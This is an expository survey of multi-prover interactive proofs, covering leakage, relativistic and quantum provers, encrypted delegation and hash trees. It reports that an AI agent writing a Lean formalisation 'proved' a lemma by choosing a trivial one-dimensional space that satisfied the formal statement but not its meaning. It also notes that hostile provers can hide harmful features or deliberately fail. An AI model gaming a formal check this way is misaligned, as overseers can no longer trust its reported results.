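In a projection game, one prover's answer determines the only answer the verifier will accept from the other. The clause-and-variable test is a projection game because A's three values fix the value B must give. Rao's bound doesn't depend on answer length, and Raz later showed it can't be improved except in the constant α.

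Holenstein also gives a version with an explicit constant. If v is the best chance of passing one test, and the provers have s possible pairs of answers, they pass n copies at once with probability at most

(1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(n / log₂ s).

In the eight-clause test, v is 23/24. A has eight possible answers and B has two, so s is 16. The formula then guarantees an error below 1% only after about 1.5 billion copies, compared with 109 rounds in sequence. The formula gives only an upper bound, and the provers' real chances may be far lower. Holenstein notes that a more careful analysis would improve the constant 6000. Even so, for a provable guarantee from a short test, asking in sequence is much better if the verifier has the time and can keep the provers apart in each round.

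Rao also covers honest provers who sometimes make mistakes. If the verifier requires provers to pass only slightly more than a fraction 1 − ε of the copies, instead of all of them, dishonest provers' chance of success still falls exponentially with n.

Much less is known about three or more provers. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) describes the general question as wide open, although researchers have solved special cases. In *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026), Braverman and Minzer prove exponential decay for one large family of games with any number of players. In these games, each player answers with a number modulo a prime, and the referee checks only whether the sum of the answers matches a target that depends on the questions.

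### What honest provers have to do

Soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but completeness also depends on what honest provers can compute. For claims in EXP, such as which side has the advantage in a chess position on a board of any size, Babai and colleagues show that honest provers need only exponential time, though this is still impractical for large inputs. The certificate records one deterministic computation, so each prover can work out any entry by rerunning it.

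Claims in NEXP are harder because there may be many valid certificates, and honest provers have to answer from the same one. The provers could agree to use the first one in dictionary order, but the best method Babai and colleagues know for finding it needs an exponential-time computer with an oracle for NP. They do not know whether provers with the power of NEXP would be enough.

The claim also has to be written as a formula, because the verifier builds its polynomial from that formula. "This program never writes outside its own folder" can be written this way if the programming language has exact rules. To do the same for "This program does what the customer wants", somebody first has to define what the customer wants.

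If the verifier accepts, the claim is very probably true, but the verifier learns nothing about the provers' intentions. Hostile provers can prove that a program meets its specification without disclosing a harmful feature that the specification doesn't rule out. A rejection may also be misleading because, as Babai and colleagues note, dishonest provers can deliberately fail to prove a true claim.

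For smaller claims the provers have much less work to do. Babai and colleagues describe joint work with Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy on "transparent proofs". Someone who already has an ordinary formal proof can convert it into transparent form in polynomial time. A verifier can then check it in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its length. For a proof of a trillion bits, the logarithm is about 40 and its cube is about 64,000. The verifier doesn't have time to read the theorem either, so the theorem must also be written in an error-correcting code, which makes small changes to its wording detectable. Feige and Kilian show in *Two Prover Protocols* that claims in NP have one-round proofs with two provers in which message length grows only with the logarithm of the input length and the error can be made smaller than any chosen constant.

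An ordinary computer program can also play the role of the provers. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a program checker as a procedure that tests a program's answer to one particular input by running the program on other inputs as well. The checker very probably approves the program if it is correct on all inputs, and very probably finds a fault if the answer being tested is wrong. The program must give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so it behaves like a fixed oracle and the checker needs no second prover. Babai and colleagues show that the hardest problems in EXP have such checkers, but leave open whether the hardest problems in NP do.

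## When provers can exchange messages

Two isolated provers can prove any true claim in NEXP. In practice, however, all the provers may be able to communicate freely, they may be able to exchange only a few bits, or some may be able to communicate while others remain isolated.

### Free communication

Provers who can exchange any number of messages are equivalent to a single prover. A protocol that relies on isolation, such as the eight-clause test, may then accept every false claim, but a protocol that is sound against a single prover stays sound. In the sum-check for the three-variable formula, the verifier computed the last value itself, so the check would be just as sound with two provers in constant contact. A verifier that cannot keep provers apart can therefore still check claims in PSPACE if it has time for many rounds.

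The loss is larger with few rounds. Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, point out that two isolated provers need only one round for everything in NEXP, while a single prover with a fixed number of rounds can only prove claims in AM, a randomised version of NP. The loss is greatest for short protocols for NP, with questions of about log n bits and answers of constant length. They have only polynomially many pairs of questions, and a prover who sees both questions can pick the best answers for each pair separately. The verifier could find those answers itself, so the provers no longer help it.

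Provers can also communicate through the verifier, for instance if its question to one prover depends on another prover's answer. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs: Unsound Foundations* (Crépeau and Yang, 2017) reports that some published zero-knowledge protocols have this flaw, which puts their soundness in doubt even if the provers have no other channel.

### A limited number of leaked bits

Suppose the provers exchange at most L bits over the whole protocol, and this lets them get a false claim accepted with probability p. Isolated provers could imitate them. Before questioning starts, they use shared dice to make up a sequence of L bits. During questioning, each behaves as if these were the messages that had passed between them. The made-up sequence matches the one that the leaking provers would have produced with probability 2⁻ᴸ, and whenever it does, the imitators give the same answers.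 They therefore pass with probability at least p × 2⁻ᴸ. But isolated provers cannot pass with a probability above the soundness error δ, so

p ≤ 2ᴸ × δ.

The bound holds regardless of which prover sends the bits or what they mean, but the verifier has to count every form the exchange can take. If a prover may send one bit in any of 652 rounds, or stay silent throughout, there are 2 × 652 + 1 = 1,305 possible forms. The one bit therefore counts as more than ten bits, because its timing also carries information.

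In the eight-clause test, 652 rounds bring the soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If 20 bits leak, the bound rises to 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The obvious way to use the leak is to use one bit in each of 20 rounds. The provers then pass those rounds for certain, but their overall chance of success grows only by a factor of about 2.3, far less than the million-fold increase the bound allows. For some other tests, the bound is exact. If the verifier sends A a random 40-bit number and asks B to repeat it, isolated provers succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If A can leak 20 bits to B, B has to guess only the other 20 and succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰.

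More rounds can make up for a leak of known size. Each leaked bit doubles the bound on the error, and about 16 further rounds halve it, so the verifier needs 978 rounds to guarantee an error below 2⁻⁴⁰ despite 20 leaked bits. Extra rounds provide no guarantee if the number of leaked bits grows too quickly with the number of rounds. If one bit leaks every ten rounds, for example, the bound rises by about 31% every ten rounds.

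Asadi and colleagues use the same guessing argument to prove their version of the bound, in which the verifier runs many copies of a test at once. Jain and Kundu (2021) had already noted in *A direct product theorem for quantum communication complexity* that cn bits of communication raise the chance of winning n copies of a game by a factor of at most 2^(cn), even if the players share entangled particles.

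Asadi and colleagues use the bound to show that MIP = NEXP still holds when the provers can leak p(n) bits, for any polynomial p. For every language in NEXP, they construct a one-round protocol with two provers that stays sound under this leakage. They take a protocol with answers of constant length and run many copies in parallel, choosing the number of copies in proportion to the leak. By Raz's theorem, the error falls exponentially with the number of copies, and with enough copies this outweighs the factor of 2ᴸ. The questions in such a protocol must be longer than the leak, because otherwise the provers could tell each other their questions. The verifier therefore needs a reliable limit on the leak before it can set the length of the questions.

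A second method works when only A can send bits to B. Without a leak, B's plan is one fixed list of values, but L bits let A choose among 2ᴸ lists that the provers prepared beforehand. In the eight-clause formula, two lists are enough. Setting every variable to true violates only "not x or not y or not z", and setting every variable to false violates only "x or y or z". At least one of these lists satisfies whichever clause A receives, and A uses one bit to tell B which list to use.

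To prevent this, the verifier needs a set of conditions such that no list satisfies more than 1/2ᴸ⁺¹ of them. All 2ᴸ lists together then satisfy at most half the conditions, so at least half the time the verifier picks a condition that every list breaks. When it does, and each condition has k variables, it catches A's lie with probability at least 1/k, as in the eight-clause test. The overall probability of catching the lie is therefore at least 1/(2k). Clauses with three true-or-false variables won't work, because some list always satisfies 7/8 of them. Asadi and colleagues instead use recent versions of the PCP theorem in which variables can take more values and the satisfiable share can be made arbitrarily small.

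This method keeps the questions short, at about 2 log n bits for a constant leak. But for leaks that grow with log n, the provable bound on the soundness error approaches 1 as n increases. The bound could be held constant if the Sliding Scale Conjecture, an unproven statement about PCPs from 1993, is true.

### When only some provers can talk

Suppose ten dishonest provers face the eight-clause test, and four of them can talk freely to one another. In each round the verifier picks two provers at random and sends one a clause and the other a variable. Both belong to the group of four with probability 4/10 × 3/9 = 12/90, and then they pass for certain. Any other pair passes with probability at most 23/24. A member of the group can consult the other three, but they know nothing about a question put to an outsider. The provers therefore pass a round with probability at most

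12/90 + 78/90 × 23/24 = 347/360 ≈ 0.964.

To get an error below 1%, the verifier can compensate for this by running 126 rounds instead of 109, but it has to draw a new pair for every round. If it drew one pair at the start and questioned only those two provers, it would pick two members of the group with probability 12/90. Those two would pass every round, so the soundness error would never fall below 13%, however many rounds it ran.

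The table gives the same calculation for other groups among ten provers.

| Provers who can talk to one another | Highest chance of passing a round | Rounds for an error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.958 | 109 |
| 2 | 0.959 | 111 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 126 |
| 6 | 0.972 | 164 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 291 |
| 9 | 0.992 | 551 |
| 10 | 1 | no number is enough |

A single prover outside the group still partly protects the verifier, because the verifier questions it alongside a group member in one round out of five. But provers can relay messages. If the first prover can talk to the second, the second to the third, and so on, nine links connect all ten provers, although 36 of the 45 pairs have no direct link. The verifier therefore has to count every pair that can communicate by any route, including through provers it isn't questioning in that round.

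### Separation by distance

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. A verifier can use this to isolate two provers without inspecting their equipment. It places an agent near each prover, and the agents send their questions at the same moment. Each agent accepts an answer only if it arrives before light that left the other agent when the questions were sent. An answer that meets this deadline cannot depend on the other question. The verifier has to trust its agents' clocks and positions, but it doesn't need to know where the provers are or whether they have hidden radios. The provers can talk between rounds without weakening the guarantee, because the next questions are new.

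A prover's whole answer has to arrive before the deadline, so longer answers require the provers to be farther apart. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* notes that an earlier protocol would have required a prover to exchange millions of bits with its verifier, which meant placing the provers very far apart. In the paper's own protocols, each prover replies with just two digits, each 0, 1 or 2.

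In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020), Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues simplified one of these protocols and ran it in Geneva. The provers claimed that a graph with 588 dots and 1,097 lines could be coloured with three colours. For each round, they shared two lists that each gave every dot a number from 0 to 2. Each dot's two numbers added up, modulo 3, to its colour. The provers reshuffled the colours every round so that the verifier learned nothing about the colouring.

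Each agent named a line and one of the two lists, and its prover read out that list's numbers for the dots at both ends of the line. In one round out of five, the agents asked about the same line but different lists, so they could add the numbers at each end to get the two colours and check that they differed. In the other rounds, they asked about the same list and two lines that shared a dot, and the numbers for that dot had to match. This check stops the provers from inventing numbers to suit each line, just as B's answer restrains A in the eight-clause test.

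Alikhani and colleagues ran the protocol at two distances. They synchronised the agents with GPS clocks at the longer distance and with a signal through an optical fibre at the shorter one. The table also includes a later experiment in Nanjing.

| Experiment | Distance | Time light needs | Slowest exchange, with clock error | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, GPS clocks | 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | about 550,000 | about 2 s |
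| Geneva, optical fibre | 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | about 550,000 | about 1 s |
| Nanjing, GPS clocks | 300 m | 1,000 ns | 940 ns | about 220,000 | 0.22 s |

In the Geneva runs, provers with a false claim would have passed with probability at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, if they shared only ordinary information. Finding each answer took 8 nanoseconds, and most of the remaining response time was spent moving signals through the hardware. Alikhani and colleagues think the two provers could be about a metre apart with faster electronics. But these provers only had to look up and combine stored numbers. If a prover needs a full second to answer, the provers have to be about 300,000 kilometres apart, which is most of the distance to the Moon.

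Alikhani and colleagues did not know whether their protocol is secure against provers who share entangled particles. Measurements of such particles can be correlated in ways that shared random numbers cannot reproduce. Adding a third prover would give a proven guarantee, but only after about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which would take more than 60,000 years at a million rounds per second.

Weng, Li and colleagues, who ran the Nanjing experiment, reduced the number of rounds to about 220,000 with two provers in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025). The first prover seals each dot's colour in an envelope like those in the 1988 protocol, and the second opens only the envelopes for the two ends of one randomly chosen line. Weng and colleagues claim an error of e⁻¹⁰⁰ against entangled provers.

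Their proof supports less than that. It starts from a fixed colouring, which must have at least one faulty line if the claim is false. It then bounds the provers' chance of changing a colour when the verifier picks such a line. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that entangled provers might follow a strategy that matches no fixed colouring, but reply that a proof of an NP claim is by definition an ordinary string of bits. But dishonest provers have no such proof, and soundness has to hold whatever strategy they use.

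They also say that the Geneva experiment's corrections for delay could give provers a way to cheat. Alikhani and colleagues had subtracted 112 nanoseconds from the short-distance measurement to account for delays inside the verifier's equipment. Without that subtraction, an exchange could have taken up to 304 nanoseconds, over the limit of 200. The long-distance run had 460 nanoseconds to spare, so an adjustment of that size would not have affected it.

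### Quantum questions for provers who may talk

In *Quantum Multi Prover Interactive Proofs with Communicating Provers*, Ben Or, Hassidim and Pilpel (2008) let the provers exchange as many ordinary, non-quantum messages as they like. The verifier sends each prover a superposition, a quantum state that combines two questions. A prover can attach the right answer to both questions without finding out which two they are. If it measures the state to learn something it could tell its partner, it damages the superposition, and the verifier may notice.

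The protocol uses a formula in which every choice of values breaks at least a fixed share of the clauses:

1. The verifier picks two random clauses, a variable from the first clause and another random variable. It sends A a superposition of the clauses and B a superposition of the variables, and keeps a quantum record linked to each.
2. A attaches values to its clauses and B to its variables, and they return the states.
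3. The verifier tells A which clauses and variables it chose, and A sends back all their values as ordinary bits.
4. The verifier checks that A's values satisfy the first clause and agree on the variable taken from it. It then compares the returned states with the states that those values should have produced.

Identical states always pass the comparison in step 4, but damaged ones sometimes fail. If A's measurement gives a result that is p times as likely for one clause as for the other, the verifier catches A with probability at least 1/2 − √p/(1 + p). This bound is zero when p is 1, because A has then learned nothing about which clause it holds. It is about 3% when p is 2 and 21% when p is 10.

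Even a little information might help the provers coordinate, so this trade-off doesn't prove soundness by itself. Ben Or and colleagues complete the proof by showing that if provers who measure too little to risk detection could beat the limit here, they could also beat it in the ordinary clause-and-variable test, where they cannot talk at all.

They conclude that two provers can prove every true claim in NEXP in two rounds of this kind. Honest provers always pass, and the soundness error is a constant below 1, though very close to it. In one case, the proof guarantees only about a one in seven billion chance of detection, so the verifier would need about 32 billion repetitions to bring the error below 1%.

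The result also requires that the provers share no entanglement, and the verifier has to make sure of this before questioning them. With entangled particles, the provers could use ordinary messages to send each other quantum states. They would then amount to a single quantum prover, and the protocol could not handle any problem outside EXP.

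## Correlation without messages, and one machine in place of several provers

Isolation stops provers from exchanging messages, but their answers can still be correlated. Shared random numbers produce one kind of correlation, entangled particles produce a stronger kind, and mathematicians have defined a kind stronger than both. What a verifier can check depends on which kind the provers have.

### The CHSH game

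The CHSH game shows the difference. It is named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who found the inequality it is based on. The verifier sends a random bit x to prover A and a random bit y to prover B, and each prover replies with one bit. The provers win if their replies are equal, except when x and y are both 1, when they must differ.

Suppose the provers follow a fixed plan. If they win whenever at least one question is 0, then A's reply to 0 must equal both of B's replies, and A's reply to 1 must equal B's reply to 0. All four replies are then the same, so the provers lose when both questions are 1. They can therefore win on at most three of the four question pairs, for instance by always replying 0. This makes their best chance of winning 3/4, and shared dice don't raise it.

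With a pair of entangled particles they can do better. Each prover takes one particle and measures it at an angle that depends on the question. Each result by itself is a fair coin toss, but the two results agree with probability cos² θ, where θ is the difference between the angles. Cleve and colleagues give the best choice of angles:

| x, y | A's angle | B's angle | Difference | Chance that the replies agree | To win, the replies must |
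|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | agree |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | agree |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | agree |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | 14.6% | differ |

The provers win with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854, on every pair of questions. A theorem by Boris Tsirelson shows that no entangled strategy does better.

The strongest correlations are limited only by the no-signalling condition. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (Ito, 2009) defines this condition as requiring that the distribution of each prover's answers not depend on the other prover's question. For example, a device could toss a fair coin to choose A's reply, then give B the same reply, or the opposite one if both questions are 1. Provers using this device win every time. But each prover's reply is a fair coin toss whatever question the other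 received, so they cannot use the device to send each other any information.

Nobody can build this device from isolated parts, since it would exceed Tsirelson's bound. No-signalling strategies are still useful in proofs because they include every entangled strategy. As Gutoski points out, a protocol that is sound against every no-signalling strategy is also sound against provers who share entangled particles.

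### How entanglement can defeat a test

Some tests are worthless against provers who share entanglement. Suppose the provers claim to have a 3 × 3 grid of bits in which every row contains an even number of 1s and every column an odd number. No such grid exists, because the total number of 1s would be even counted by rows and odd counted by columns. The verifier asks A for a random row or column and B for one random entry in it, then checks that A's answer has the required even or odd number of 1s and that B's bit matches A's.

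This is the clause-and-variable test again, with the six rows and columns as the clauses. Provers who share only random bits therefore fail with probability at least 1/18 (1/6 × 1/3). Cleve and colleagues show that provers who share two entangled pairs of particles never fail, so repeating the test doesn't help the verifier.

In other tests entanglement does less damage. Suppose the provers claim that a ring of 101 dots can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. The verifier can ask each prover for the colour of one dot, giving them either the same dot or two neighbouring dots. Ordinary provers fail about once in 202 rounds, and entangled ones about once in 16,500. The verifier can still catch entangled provers, but needs about 80 times as many rounds.

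Ji and colleagues recount a 2012 result showing that entanglement barely raises the provers' chance of passing the particular tests behind MIP = NEXP. A verifier can therefore still check any claim in NEXP even if cheating provers share entanglement, and honest provers do not need any.

### Why stronger correlation can help the verifier

Honest provers can use entanglement too. In the CHSH game, for example, a verifier could require the provers to win 85% of the time over many rounds. Only entangled provers can do this, so the verifier can build protocols around the requirement that would be impossible with unentangled provers. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) also argues that better-equipped provers let the verifier set harder tasks.

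Whether the verifier gains overall depends on how hard it is to compute the provers' best chance of winning. Anyone who could compute that chance could settle the claim without the provers, so claims can be hard to settle only if this computation is hard.

For provers with shared randomness, the computation is a search through exponentially long tables of answers, which leads to NEXP. Entangled provers may share any number of particles, so a search through their strategies has no fixed stopping point, and the class grows to RE. No-signalling strategies form the largest set, but the condition that defines them is just a set of linear equations between probabilities. Finding the best chance of winning is therefore a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently, and the class shrinks to PSPACE or EXP.

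| What the provers share | Best chance in the CHSH game | Number of provers | Claims they can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 3/4 | two or more | NEXP |
| Entangled particles | about 0.854 | two or more | RE |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 1 | two | PSPACE |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 1 | polynomially many | EXP |

### Entangled provers and programs that stop

Ji and colleagues' result for entangled provers is MIP\* = RE, where the star stands for entanglement. If a program eventually stops, two entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of this in one round, however long the program takes.

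Nothing outside RE is provable in this way, because a computer can search for a winning strategy. It tries entangled strategies one after another, increasing the number of particles and the precision as it goes. If the claim is true, it eventually finds a strategy that wins often enough, and otherwise it searches forever.

The proof that everything in RE is provable starts with a family of games. In game n, the provers can win with certainty if the program stops within n steps, and with probability at most 1/2 otherwise. Ji and colleagues construct a compression procedure that turns this family into one in which game n covers 2ⁿ steps, while the verifier's work still grows polynomially with n. Compressing again gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. To avoid repeating this forever, they define a family of games that the procedure leaves unchanged. Its first game covers any number of steps, so the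 provers can win it with certainty if the program ever stops, and with probability at most 1/2 if it doesn't.

To compress a game, the verifier must avoid long questions and long answers. It has the provers generate their own questions by measuring their shared particles, and checks that they do so honestly with tests related to the CHSH game. It replaces the long answers with encoded proofs, which it reads in only a few places. These steps narrow the gap between the probabilities of accepting true and false claims, and parallel repetition restores it.

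The verifier's work stays small, but to win a compressed game even half the time, the honest provers need an entangled state whose dimension grows at least doubly exponentially with n. The theorem therefore offers no practical way to check that a program stops.

The result also depends on the definition of entanglement. Ji and colleagues use the usual one, in which each prover has a separate quantum system. A more general definition lets both provers measure one common system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. *MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) shows that provers with this more general entanglement can prove exactly the claims in coRE, the class of problems in which a computer can confirm every "no" in finite time. For example, they can convince the verifier that a program never stops, but they cannot in general convince it that a program does stop.

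The two definitions therefore differ, which settled Connes' embedding problem, a long-standing question in mathematics. Experiments cannot yet test which definition describes nature, because the game that Ji and colleagues constructed for this purpose has on the order of 10²⁰ questions and answers. Lin also simplifies the compression procedure and gives another proof of MIP\* = RE, which no longer needs the lower bound on the provers' entanglement.

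### Checking the proof by machine

The first version of the proof that MIP\* = RE relied on an earlier analysis of a test for entangled provers. The test checks whether the provers answer from a low-degree polynomial, much as Babai and colleagues' test does for ordinary provers. The analysis had a gap, which also affected several other results. Ji and colleagues repaired the proof by switching to a weaker test, which limits the degree in each variable separately.

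In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a proof that the weaker test is sound, in a form that the program Lean can check. The agents produced 126,367 lines in 63 days under human supervision. The work uncovered several mistakes in the published argument, but the conclusion still holds once they are corrected. For example, one parameter has to be at least 400 times as large as the printed condition required.

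Lean checks that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. At one point an agent "proved" a lemma about approximating a measurement by choosing an unrelated one-dimensional space where the formal statement was trivially true. A co-author of the original paper on the test therefore compared the final theorem with the published one. Lu and colleagues report that Thomas Vidick, who helped prove MIP\* = RE, has since used their library to complete a machine-checked proof of the whole theorem.

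The published error bound also leaves the theorem far from practical use. If provers fail the test with probability ε, the bound on how far their answers deviate from a polynomial is at least 100,000 × ε^(1/40000). The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Lu and colleagues improved the exponent to 1/8192.

### What no-signalling provers can get away with

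The eight-clause test gives no protection against no-signalling provers. Each clause fails for only one combination of values, so there are two opposite combinations that both satisfy it, such as T F F and F T T for "x or y or z". Suppose A's reply is one of these two, chosen by a coin toss, and B's reply always matches A's value for the same variable. The provers then pass every time.

This strategy satisfies the no-signalling condition because B's reply is equally likely to be true or false whichever clause A received, and A's reply doesn't depend on B's question. The same strategy works for every formula with three different variables in each clause, including those the PCP theorem produces. The earlier soundness proof fails because B no longer answers from a fixed table.

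A different test still works for claims in PSPACE. It starts from a single-prover protocol, such as the sum-check, in which the verifier's messages are random numbers. The verifier sends A the numbers for all the rounds at once, and sends B only those up to a randomly chosen round. Their replies must match for the rounds that B has seen. A could try to use later numbers when it answers for earlier rounds, but its answers must match B's, which the no-signalling condition keeps independent of numbers that B never received.

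Cai, Condon and Lipton designed this protocol for ordinary provers. *Oracularization and Two-Prover One-Round Interactive Proofs against Nonlocal Strategies* (2008) shows that its soundness error stays exponentially small against no-signalling provers. Ito then proved that one-round proofs with two no-signalling provers cannot go beyond PSPACE. The linear program for the provers' best chance of winning is exponentially large, but its special form lets a parallel algorithm solve it approximately very fast. A long-known result converts such an algorithm into one that uses only a polynomial amount of memory.

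More provers help because the no-signalling condition applies to every group of them, so no group's answers may depend on the questions put to the others. According to *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (Holden and Kalai, 2019), Kalai, Raz and Rothblum showed that polynomially many provers can prove everything in EXP. These provers cannot prove anything outside EXP, because a computer can solve the linear program in exponential time.

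Intuitively, the step from PSPACE reaches EXP but not NEXP because a deterministic computation leaves nothing to choose. In a record of such a computation, a few earlier entries determine each later one, and the verifier knows the input at the start. If the provers' answers are consistent on every small group of entries, the correctness of the input entries carries over to each later entry in turn. A certificate for a claim in NEXP also contains free choices, which no-signalling provers can leave undecided, as they do with the coin tosses in the eight-clause test.

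Between these two cases, Holden and Kalai proved that systems with up to about √(log n) provers cannot go beyond PSPACE if the soundness error must be negligible, meaning it falls faster than one over any polynomial in n. Even when n is a million, √(log₂ n) is only about 4.5. Their theorem does not exclude a system for all of EXP with three provers and a soundness error of 1/3. Parallel repetition, the usual way to reduce the error by asking many questions at once, might not work for such a system, because Holmgren and Yang found that it can fail with more than two no-signalling provers.

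### Encrypted questions for one machine

No-signalling strategies describe fairly exactly what a single machine can do when it plays all the provers and cannot read the questions. They are therefore of more than theoretical interest, even though isolated provers cannot carry out all of them.

The method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result comes out encrypted under the same key as the input. The verifier takes a one-round protocol with several provers and runs it with one machine:

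1. It chooses the questions as usual, draws a separate secret key for each one, and encrypts each question under its own key.
2. It sends all the encrypted questions to the machine.
3. For each question, the machine runs the program of the prover who would have received it, and obtains an answer encrypted under that question's key.
4. The verifier decrypts the answers and checks them as it would check those of separate provers.

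A dishonest machine can use all the encrypted questions in any computation, but if the encryption is secure, the distribution of each answer cannot detectably depend on the other questions. Suppose the first answer did depend noticeably on the second question. An attacker without the second key could then create the first key himself, give the machine both encrypted questions, and decrypt the first answer. This would tell him something about the second question, which secure encryption rules out.

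But this is only the no-signalling condition. The answers may still be correlated in ways that isolated provers could not achieve. Detecting such a correlation requires decrypting both answers, which takes both keys, so the correlation does not help anyone break the encryption.

Researchers overlooked this gap at first. Holden and Kalai credit the idea of turning several provers into one encrypted machine to Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel. In 2000, Aiello, Bhatt, Ostrovsky and Rajagopalan used this idea to propose a one-round system for NP, in which a machine looks up entries in a written proof without learning which ones. Their soundness argument assumed that the machine had to answer every query from the same fixed table. Secure encryption does not guarantee this, since the machine could in effect use a different table for each query, chosen based on the other encrypted queries.

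Dwork, Langberg and colleagues pointed out the error in 2004. They showed that secure encryption rules out signalling, and called the correlations that might remain "spooky". They left open whether any encryption scheme allows such correlations. In 2016, Dodis, Halevi, Rothblum and Wichs constructed one that does, assuming that a standard problem about noisy linear equations is hard. Given two encrypted questions, a machine can produce two encrypted bits that each look random but whose sum, modulo 2, is any chosen function of both questions. Such a machine could win the CHSH game practically every time, whereas isolated provers with shared randomness win only three times out of four. This method therefore needs more than soundness against ordinary isolated provers.

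Kalai, Raz and Rothblum repaired it by requiring the original multi-prover protocol to be sound against no-signalling provers, even when they deviate very slightly from the no-signalling condition. They proved that such a protocol stays sound when one machine answers the encrypted questions. Together with their protocol for EXP, this gave the first one-round method for checking any deterministic computation run on an untrusted machine under standard cryptographic assumptions. For a computation of T steps, the number of provers in the underlying protocol grows as a fixed power of log T.

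The guarantee holds only against machines that cannot break the encryption, and it covers fewer claims than isolated provers can prove. It suits a claim like "This program prints 7 after a billion steps" better than one like "Some input makes this program crash", even if the machine already has such an input. The second claim is in EXP because a computer could try every input, but an honest machine would have to carry out that search and prove that it had done so correctly.

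A verifier could use the same method to question a neural network as if it were several provers, provided that the protocol is sound against no-signalling strategies. The network would then have to run on encrypted inputs, which is very slow. Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report that a system called THOR takes 10.43 minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on a single encrypted input. Without encryption, the same processor needs a few thousandths of a second, so encryption makes the model roughly 100,000 times slower. Part of the slowdown comes from functions that the encryption scheme cannot compute directly, which THOR has to approximate with additions and multiplications.

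BERT-base processes text but does not generate it. A model that generates text has to run once for each word or part of a word, so at ten minutes per run, a 500-word answer would take about three and a half days. The largest current models also have more than a thousand times as many parameters as BERT-base.

### Commitment by hash tree

In 1992, Joe Kilian found another way to replace several provers with one machine, without using encrypted computation. His method forces the machine to commit to a whole table of answers before it receives any question, so it behaves like the oracle in Fortnow and colleagues' theorem.

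It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of, for example, 256 bits. Two different inputs can have the same fingerprint, but for a good hash function nobody can find such a pair in practice. The machine arranges its table as the bottom row of a tree. It computes a fingerprint for each pair of neighbouring entries, then one for each pair of those fingerprints, and continues until only one, the root, is left.

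The protocol takes four messages. The verifier chooses the hash function, and the machine sends the root. The verifier then asks for the entries it wants to read. The machine sends those entries with the neighbouring fingerprints on the way up the tree, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root. In a table with 2⁴⁰ entries, or about a trillion, each entry comes with about 40 fingerprints, totalling 1,280 bytes.

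To change an entry after seeing the questions, the machine would need two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The soundness proof makes this precise with a thought experiment in which someone runs the machine until it has sent the root, restarts it from that point many times with different questions, and collects all its answers. If the machine ever gives two different values for the same entry, those two runs reveal a pair with the same fingerprint. Otherwise, its answers all come from one fixed table, and the PCP theorem limits how often any such table can pass when the claim is false.

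A verifier is more likely to catch a lie in each check with a fixed table than with two provers. Suppose every choice of values for a long formula breaks at least 1/8 of its clauses. As in the eight-clause test, a verifier with two provers needs 109 rounds to bring the error below 1%. With a committed table, it can read all three values of a random clause and catch a lie with probability at least 1/8, so it needs only 35 clauses for the same bound. It can ask about all 35 at once, because the machine can no longer adapt its answers to the list of questions. For a table of a trillion entries, the fingerprints total about 134 kilobytes.

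Unlike isolation, the hash tree does not stop a machine with unlimited computing power, which could find matching fingerprints by trying enough possibilities. With 256-bit fingerprints, the general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The machine must also send the root before it learns the questions. Otherwise, it can build a table that passes on exactly those questions.

Encrypted questions need only two messages, because the machine does not have to commit to anything before it receives them. The hash tree has the advantage of working directly for claims in NP. If an honest machine knows an input that crashes a program, it can encode that input as a PCP, commit to the result and prove its claim without any search.

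The main drawback of the hash tree is that the machine has to write out the whole table before it receives the first question. This is feasible for a PCP of moderate length, but impossible for the exponentially long certificates of NEXP or for a table of a language model's replies to everything it might be asked. Covering just the 100-letter questions would take more than 10¹⁴¹ entries. Isolated provers, by contrast, have to work out only the answers that the verifier requests.

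## Provers with opposed interests

Isolation, encrypted questions and hash trees all keep a prover from adjusting one answer to match another. A verifier can do without these methods if two provers want opposite outcomes. Each prover then has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the verifier only has to check the point where they disagree.

### Finding the first disputed step

In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client who pays several servers to run the same program. The client gets the correct result as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote among five servers would need three honest ones.

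Suppose provers A and B each run a program of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps and report different results. They started from the same input, so their runs must part at some step. The verifier finds it as follows:

1. It asks both provers for a fingerprint of the machine's memory after step 524,288, the halfway point. The fingerprint is the root of a hash tree over the memory.
2. If the fingerprints match, the verifier keeps the second half of the run. If they differ, it keeps the first half.
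3. It halves the remaining stretch in the same way until a single step is left, which takes 20 halvings. The provers agree on the memory before this step and disagree on the memory after it.
4. It carries out this step itself. The step uses only a few memory cells, so the provers send those cells, along with the fingerprints that link them to the root.

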